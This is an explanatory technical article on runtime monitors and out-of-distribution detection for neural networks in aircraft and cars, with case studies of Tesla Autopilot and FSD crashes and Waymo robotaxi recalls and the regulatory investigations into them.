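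Unfamiliar content can be harder to detect than blur. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the network may not have learned it. Checking the car's location would help with the Chinese sign but not the rare European sign.

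Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three monitors on a network that locates runways during landing. One checks the aircraft's position and attitude, another uses the four image measures from the German tests, and the third looks at activations, the numbers that neurons inside the network produce. The researchers also corrupted the test images without changing the flight data, so the position monitor couldn't detect the corruption. The table shows the other two, with all figures as shares of all images in that row:

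| Images | Network wrong | Wrong and missed by image monitor | Wrong and missed by activation monitor | Correct but rejected by image monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.2% | 16.1% | 16.2% | 15.0% |
| Medium noise | 60.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 40.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 32.6% | 13.4% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 21.3% | 66.6% |

The image monitor rejected every noisy image, so it caught all the errors in them, but it missed most errors under frosted blur. The activation monitor missed nearly all the errors in noisy images, probably because it checks the activations behind each detection and has nothing to check when noise makes the network overlook the runway completely. On the original images, adding the position monitor caught errors that the image monitor missed in a further 3.3% of images.

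Together, the three monitors cut the share of original images with undetected errors from 20.2% to 10.5%, but they rejected 40.8% of the images, most of which the network had handled correctly. Rejecting the same number at random would have left undetected errors in 12.0%. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that the monitors accepted. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

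### A proof that relies on the monitor

An activation monitor can do more than look for unusual inputs. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, made one part of a proof. Their subject was an Audi network that reads a camera image and calculates where a car should drive next. They wanted to prove that it never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. Nobody can express "the road bends to the right" as limits on pixels, and networks of this kind are often too large to verify as a whole. The method works around both problems:

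1. Choose a layer near the output, run the training images through the network, and record the lowest and highest activation of each neuron in that layer, for example −0.1 and 0.6.
2. Train a small second network to recognise from these activations whether the road bends to the right.
3. Run a verifier on the remaining layers only. It searches for activations within the recorded limits that make the second network report a right bend and the main network steer far left.
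4. In service, raise a warning whenever an activation leaves its recorded limits.

The verified domain D is the set of all images whose activations stay within the limits. The monitor reads these activations, so it can check directly whether an image is in D instead of estimating this from altitude or brightness. But D can't be described in terms of roads or weather. If the activations for a picture of a flooded road fall within the limits, the picture belongs to D and the monitor will accept it.

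The proof doesn't cover right bends that the second network fails to recognise, so Cheng and colleagues make the claim statistical. If 1% of images show right bends that the second network overlooks, the guarantee holds with a probability of 99%, provided that the training images this network overlooks are safe.

Using data from one stretch of German motorway, the researchers proved that, under these assumptions, the main network never steers far left in a right bend, but they couldn't prove that it never steers straight ahead there. The second network was barely better than chance at recognising traffic in neighbouring lanes, apparently because the main network had discarded that information. Separate limits for each neuron were often too loose, as separate limits for each pixel were in fog, so the researchers sometimes also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons.

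Limits based on a finite set of images cause false alarms when, for instance, a slight change in light pushes an activation just past them. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, calculated how far small changes to each training image could move the activations and widened the limits to match. Any input close enough to a training image then provably causes no alarm. On a laboratory race track, the false-alarm rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice about as often as before. Some other monitors had no false alarms but hardly ever gave a warning. Wider limits also enlarge D, so a proof that relied on the old limits may fail with the new ones.

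### Boxes around familiar activations

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) uses similar limits to detect objects from classes that the network wasn't trained on. For each class, the method collects the activations of correctly classified training images, groups them into clusters and draws the smallest box around each cluster. In operation, the monitor rejects the network's answer if the activations lie outside all the boxes for the predicted class.

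The worked example has two neurons. For one class, the training inputs produce the activations (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). The box therefore extends from 0 to 0.04 for one neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the other. If the network assigns this class to an input with activations (0.10, 0.30), the monitor rejects the answer. It accepts (0.04, 0.39), although no training activations lie in that corner of the box.

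A rejection is reliable in the limited sense that no training input used to build the boxes can cause one. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), which records only whether each neuron is on or off, offers the same assurance that a pattern reported as new really is new. Acceptance gives no such assurance, because an unfamiliar input may land inside a box. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running another kind of detector alongside theirs. They also don't prove any property of the network's outputs inside the boxes, whereas Cheng and colleagues did so for steering.

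The monitor took less than a millisecond per image on a laptop. In a test on handwritten digits with five familiar and five unfamiliar classes, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all the false alarms. But larger boxes can let more unfamiliar digits through, and never fewer, so engineers have to decide whether false alarms or missed unfamiliar digits matter more.

Another approach carries out the proof during operation. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that calculates which states a system could reach from its current one, then verifies a neural network that certifies safety for those states only. The paper demonstrates the monitor on a satellite rendezvous task. This avoids a proof over every possible state, but a check may fail only shortly before the system reaches a dangerous state.

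### Guarantees about false alarms, and about misses

The cut-offs for image measures in the German tests were a compromise between accuracy and availability. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, lets engineers choose a false-alarm rate α and derive the cut-off from it. They collect n calibration inputs from inside the domain, separate from the training data, and score how unusual each one looks. For a new input, they calculate:

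p = (1 + number of calibration inputs that look at least as unusual) / (n + 1)

The monitor raises an alarm if p is at most α. With 999 calibration images and α = 0.02, this happens when at most 19 of them look at least as unusual as the new image. An input from inside the domain has at most a 2% chance of causing a false alarm. According to *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), this guarantee is largely independent of the scoring method.

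The calibration inputs and the new input must be exchangeable, which means that they differ only by chance. Calibration images from a single sunny afternoon don't meet this condition for images from a winter morning, even if the ODD includes both. The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets that engineers might have collected, so an unlucky set can give a higher rate. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) offers a stricter cut-off that keeps the rate within the limit with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

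A monitor can have a low false-alarm rate without detecting anything. One that ignored the image and raised an alarm at random 2% of the time would satisfy the guarantee. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that its calibration can't guarantee that failures are detected without either examples of failure or assumptions about the unfamiliar conditions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) likewise restricts its guarantee to familiar data. There may always be an unfamiliar condition that produces the same scores as familiar ones, as the taped lens nearly did for brightness.

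If engineers have examples of the danger, they can limit the miss rate instead. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) does this for a camera-based fire alarm, using calibration images that must resemble those in service. The landing system's developers could photograph the site through many taped lenses and set a cut-off that catches 95% of similar images, but that guarantee wouldn't cover a cracked lens. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) also emphasises how much a monitor's design depends on data from outside the operational domain, which are often the hardest to collect.

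### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 1% of inputs come from outside the domain. The monitor detects 95% of these and raises a false alarm for 2% of the inputs from inside. For 100,000 inputs, the numbers are:

| Input | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Inside the domain | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |

The 50 undetected exits are 0.05% of all inputs. If a proof covers the whole domain, the network can violate the property without an alarm only on those 50. Without the proof, it could also do so on any of the 97,020 accepted inputs from inside the domain.

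Of the 2,930 alarms, 1,980 (about two thirds) are false. Inputs from inside the domain are so much more common than exits that even a small error rate among them can produce more alarms than the real exits do. If exits made up 0.1% of inputs instead of 1%, more than 95% of alarms would be false. With exits at 1%, detection still at 95%, and the 0.125% false-alarm rate from the race track, only about one alarm in nine would be false.

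People who receive many false alarms tend to stop trusting the alarms, a problem that *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* calls alert fatigue. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper limits on the share of alarms that are false in a set of test inputs, even if the unfamiliar inputs come from several unknown distributions.

The landing detector processes up to 15 images per second, so a 2% false-alarm rate would mean an alarm about every three seconds. If errors were independent, requiring three alarms in a row would reduce this to about one every two hours. But, as in taxiing, errors in successive images tend to share a cause, so a monitor that fails to detect a blurred lens in one image will probably fail in all of them. A 95% detection rate could therefore mean that the monitor detects nearly every exit from the domain within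 a few images, or that it misses one exit in 20 entirely.

### The seconds before the fallback takes over

Waiting for three alarms in a row takes less than a fifth of a second, but people react more slowly. In the flight tests, the monitor was not connected to the autopilot. The design relies on a pilot, who sees a warning light and a count of images outside the ODD in the last 30 seconds and decides whether to abort. The aircraft keeps flying until the pilot acts.

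Warning limits inside the ODD can buy some of this time. The distance between the warning limit and the real one has to be at least:

margin = rate of approach × total delay + measurement error

An aircraft climbing at 2 m/s goes from the 45 m warning to the 50 m limit in 2.5 seconds. If the pilot needs 5 seconds to respond, the warning has to come at 40 m, even with perfect sensors. Using the same 10 m margin at the lower limit would leave only altitudes between 30 and 40 m free of warnings. A margin also doesn't help with sudden changes, such as mud hitting the lens, so the aircraft must already be in a position from which the fallback can work when they happen.

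Torens and colleagues build on ASTM F3269-21, an industry standard in which a monitor switches from a complex function to a simpler recovery function. They note that the standard leaves users to choose the switching thresholds. If the upper altitude limit is 50 m, an aircraft hovering near that height could repeatedly cross it and switch control back and forth. Designers could prevent this by returning control to the network only below 45 m, for example.

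The recovery function also has to do something safe. If it only discards the network's output, software could treat the rejected image as an empty landing site. SMIRK, the simulated braking system, had a similar weakness because it did not brake when it rejected a detection. The hybrid collision avoidance systems could fall back on a table with the required advisory, but there is no such table for where people are standing. An air taxi can hover and check again, fly to another site or hand over to a pilot. Each option works only for a limited time or when the alternative is available, and repeated false alarms could use up all of them. A pilot watching the video would see the same blurred picture that the network receives.

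Every landing takes this detector out of its ODD, which has a lower altitude limit of 20 m. At a descent rate of 2 m/s, the last 20 m take 10 seconds, long enough for someone to walk onto the landing site. An air taxi whose detector had these limits would need another way to watch the ground during that time, such as a camera at the site or a second network trained on images from low altitude.

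## Driver assistance used outside its intended conditions

Accidents involving Tesla's and Waymo's vehicles are relevant to robustness proofs because anyone who relies on a proof over a domain D has to assume that the inputs stay in D. US investigations and recalls show how cars on public roads get into conditions that their makers had excluded or had not prepared them for. The accidents neither support nor refute a formal proof about these vehicles' neural networks, because none is publicly known.

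### Autopilot on a road with intersections

In 2016, a Tesla driver died near Williston, Florida, in a crash with a truck that had turned across his path. He was using Autopilot, a driver assistance system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can make recommendations but can't enforce them, investigated the crash.

According to Axios' *Tesla's safeguards 'lacking' in self-driving car crash* (2017), the crash happened on a four-lane road that was not limited-access, so other vehicles could cross it. Autopilot did not detect the truck, and the NTSB said that collision-mitigation systems are not designed to detect crossing and turning traffic. Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot on roads with intersections. The software still allowed automated steering there at up to 90 mph, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB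 Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017). The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the system had "worked as designed", so the crash is an example of the hazards that the SOTIF standard addresses, which arise without a component failure.

A proof over camera images would not have kept the car off that road. The road type is a condition of the operational design domain (ODD) that a single image may not reveal, like the speed limit in the first section's daylight example. A divided road can look much like a motorway between intersections, and when an intersection or a crossing truck comes into view, the driver may have little time to react.

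The design also depended on an attentive driver, and images of the road don't show whether the driver is paying attention. KQED reported that this driver had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37.5 minutes in which cruise control and lane keeping were active. HackerNoon's *Was Tesla responsible for the 2016 Autopilot crash* quotes the board's findings that drivers could use Autopilot on roads for which Tesla had not intended it, and that the car let this driver continue in automated mode for almost 6 minutes at a stretch despite the need for attention.

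The NTSB recommended that manufacturers build in a safeguard to prevent the use of partial automation in conditions it was not designed for (H-17-41 in *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*). According to EHS Today, the board also wanted a method for verifying such safeguards. Sumwalt suggested using satellite positioning and maps. That would be a simple and fairly reliable way to monitor road type, like the altitude check on the drone, but a map can't show that the sun is shining into the camera.

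Tesla responded that it would evaluate the recommendations and that Autopilot improves safety overall. ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation* describes two changes Tesla had already made after the crash. The car warned drivers sooner when their hands were off the wheel, and it took the type of road into account when timing the warnings. These changes fall short of H-17-41 because a driver on the wrong kind of road would only get an earlier warning, while the board wanted the car to make Autopilot unavailable there.

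### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Unlike the NTSB, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, can seek a recall. On 17 October 2024, it opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that requires constant supervision and perceives the road only through cameras.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which is required before it can pursue a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*).

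| | Preliminary evaluation, October 2024 | Engineering analysis, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Vehicles (estimated) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Suspected problem | FSD's controls do not react appropriately to reduced visibility | FSD's degradation detection does not recognise the problem and warn the driver appropriately |

The last row shows that the investigation's focus moved from the driving to the degradation detection system, which Tesla introduced when it began phasing out radar in mid-2021. This system is a runtime monitor that is meant to detect when the cameras' visibility is no longer good enough.

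NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

An alert just before impact is of little use. At 30 metres per second (67 mph), a driver who takes 2 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 124 m to stop. The alert therefore has to come at least 4 seconds before the car would hit a stationary obstacle.

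The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its crash report to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. In a second document with the same title, NHTSA announced that it would also analyse six more recent incidents.

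### What the regulator wants to know

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, contains 24 requests, several of which could apply to any runtime monitor. The agency asks which kinds of reduced visibility the system cannot recognise, and how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, its detection, the alert and the handover to the driver. It also asks for the numbers of correct detections, misses and false alarms, and for any change in the miss rate after Tesla made FSD brake less often for false detections.

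NHTSA also asks Tesla about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It requests any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they had to intervene. If drivers are less likely to notice the new alert, the change weakens the safeguard even with perfect detection.

Drivers may also not know what the alert is for. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), investigators wrote that the driver in these crashes "may not be aware that he or she is responsible for selection" of the ODD. A driver who believed some public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, would have no reason to take over in fog. The 2026 letter quotes 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. In one, Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". In another, the company wrote that FSD "can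 drive in whiteout conditions".

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those about the individual crashes and the alerts. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as ongoing.

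### A driverless taxi on a flooded road

Waymo runs driverless taxis, so nobody in the car can take over. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected the hazard and slowed the car but still drove it into the water, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). The flood swept the car into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that another empty Waymo taxi had to be rescued from high water in the same city on 4 April.

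Detection therefore worked, at least partly, but the fallback did not. Slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle, but on this road the car needed to stop before the water or turn back.

Stopping can also be the wrong response. During widespread power failures in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's taxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock. Although a stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone, many of them can block a city's streets, possibly including emergency vehicles' routes. A fallback's safety may depend on how many vehicles use it at once, and that effect can't be measured by testing a single vehicle.

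After the flood, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps on the same day. It also suspended its San Antonio service. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that Waymo decided on 24 April to recall 3,791 vehicles. In May, the permanent software remedy was still in development.

Waymo first narrowed the ODD. It said it had refined its operations during intense rain and limited access to areas where flash floods might occur. These restrictions help only if rain and location reliably predict standing water, and a road can stay flooded long after the rain stops.

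Public accounts don't establish whether the taxi was outside its ODD when it reached the water. Waymo added restrictions afterwards, which suggests that the earlier limits had permitted the trip. If so, the limits were too wide, and checking them more carefully would not have prevented the incident.

Besides weather, construction zones and police hand signals also caused problems. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past signs closing a ramp. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 recalls of all 4,488 Waymo vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had not stayed stopped when police signalled by hand. Engineers can represent construction zones and hand signals only through examples.

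### Who has to notice

The level of automation determines whether the driver or the system is responsible for detecting that the car has left its intended conditions. NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* explains that drivers using partial automation must supervise constantly and be ready to take control at any time. An automated driving system controls the vehicle and avoids hazards within its domain, according to NTSB testimony published by the Senate Commerce Committee.

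| Case | Who had to notice | Available information | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot, 2016 | Driver | Tesla's written warning, the view of the road | The driver used Autopilot on the wrong kind of road, and the car allowed it |
| FSD in reduced visibility | Driver, helped by the car's alerts | The view of the road, any alert | Alerts came too late or not at all |
| Waymo on a flooded road | Vehicle, with the company setting weather and area limits | Sensors, maps, weather data | The car slowed but did not stop |

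A driver can easily recognise an intersection but cannot easily tell whether a camera's image is still usable. The cameras are in different positions from the driver's eyes and respond differently to glare, so the road may look clear to the driver when an important part of the image is white. The alert therefore matters much more for FSD in glare than it did for Autopilot at Williston.

Drivers also find it harder to supervise a system that usually works. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. According to Digital Trends, nobody had independently confirmed that FSD was active. If his account is right, he was responsible for noticing the closure but could not have done so.

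A company that operates its own fleet can act for all its vehicles at once. Waymo restricted every affected taxi on the day of the flood, without having to contact individual owners. A fleet operator can also use information that no single car has, such as a citywide flood warning. But a gap in the company's rules affects the entire fleet in the same way.

### What the figures can show

The count of nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles doesn't measure how often FSD leaves the conditions it can handle, because most exits probably end without a crash. Nine crashes would correspond to about 9,000 exits if one exit in 1,000 led to a crash that investigators identified, or about nine million if one in a million did.

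The crash count is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. The definition of a relevant crash has also changed. The 2024 letter includes crashes in which FSD was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash, but the 2026 letter shortens this to 15 seconds.

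The number of vehicles doesn't show how much people use FSD, or where. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would give a crash rate per FSD mile but not per mile in fog or glare. If the nine crashes happened over a billion miles with FSD engaged, the rate would be one crash per 111 million miles. But if only a million of those miles were in reduced visibility, the rate in those conditions would be one per 111,000 miles.

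Waymo's figures have the same limitation. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) cites more than half a million trips a week and, from Waymo's own data, a far lower rate of pedestrian crashes than human drivers have. Neither figure shows how often the taxis encountered flooded roads or how often they stopped in time. The recall report's estimated defect rate of 100% doesn't show this either, since it presumably means that every recalled vehicle had the faulty software, not that every one would drive into a flood.

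Outsiders often can't tell whether a crash happened outside the intended conditions. On 30 September 2026, a passenger died when a Tesla left the road in Naples, Florida. According to UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity during fatal crash in Florida* (2026), Tesla confirmed to NHTSA that Autopilot or FSD had been active, but kept confidential whether the road met the system's operating conditions. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) also question how much the public can learn from redacted federal records.

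Investigators need a boundary to count exits, and NHTSA had to write its own for visibility. It defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle can't clear, for instance with wipers or headlights, and that prevent the system "from properly classifying objects or the pathway ahead". The same fog may therefore count as reduced visibility for one version of the software but not another, and nobody can identify an exit without knowing how well the system performed. With a fixed limit, such as 200 m of visibility, investigators could identify exits by comparing trips with weather records, whether or not anything went wrong. In its 2026 letter, NHTSA asks Tesla how far FSD can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and at what visibility or fog density. With those answers, engineers could set such a limit and use it in the fog formula to define a domain for a verifier.
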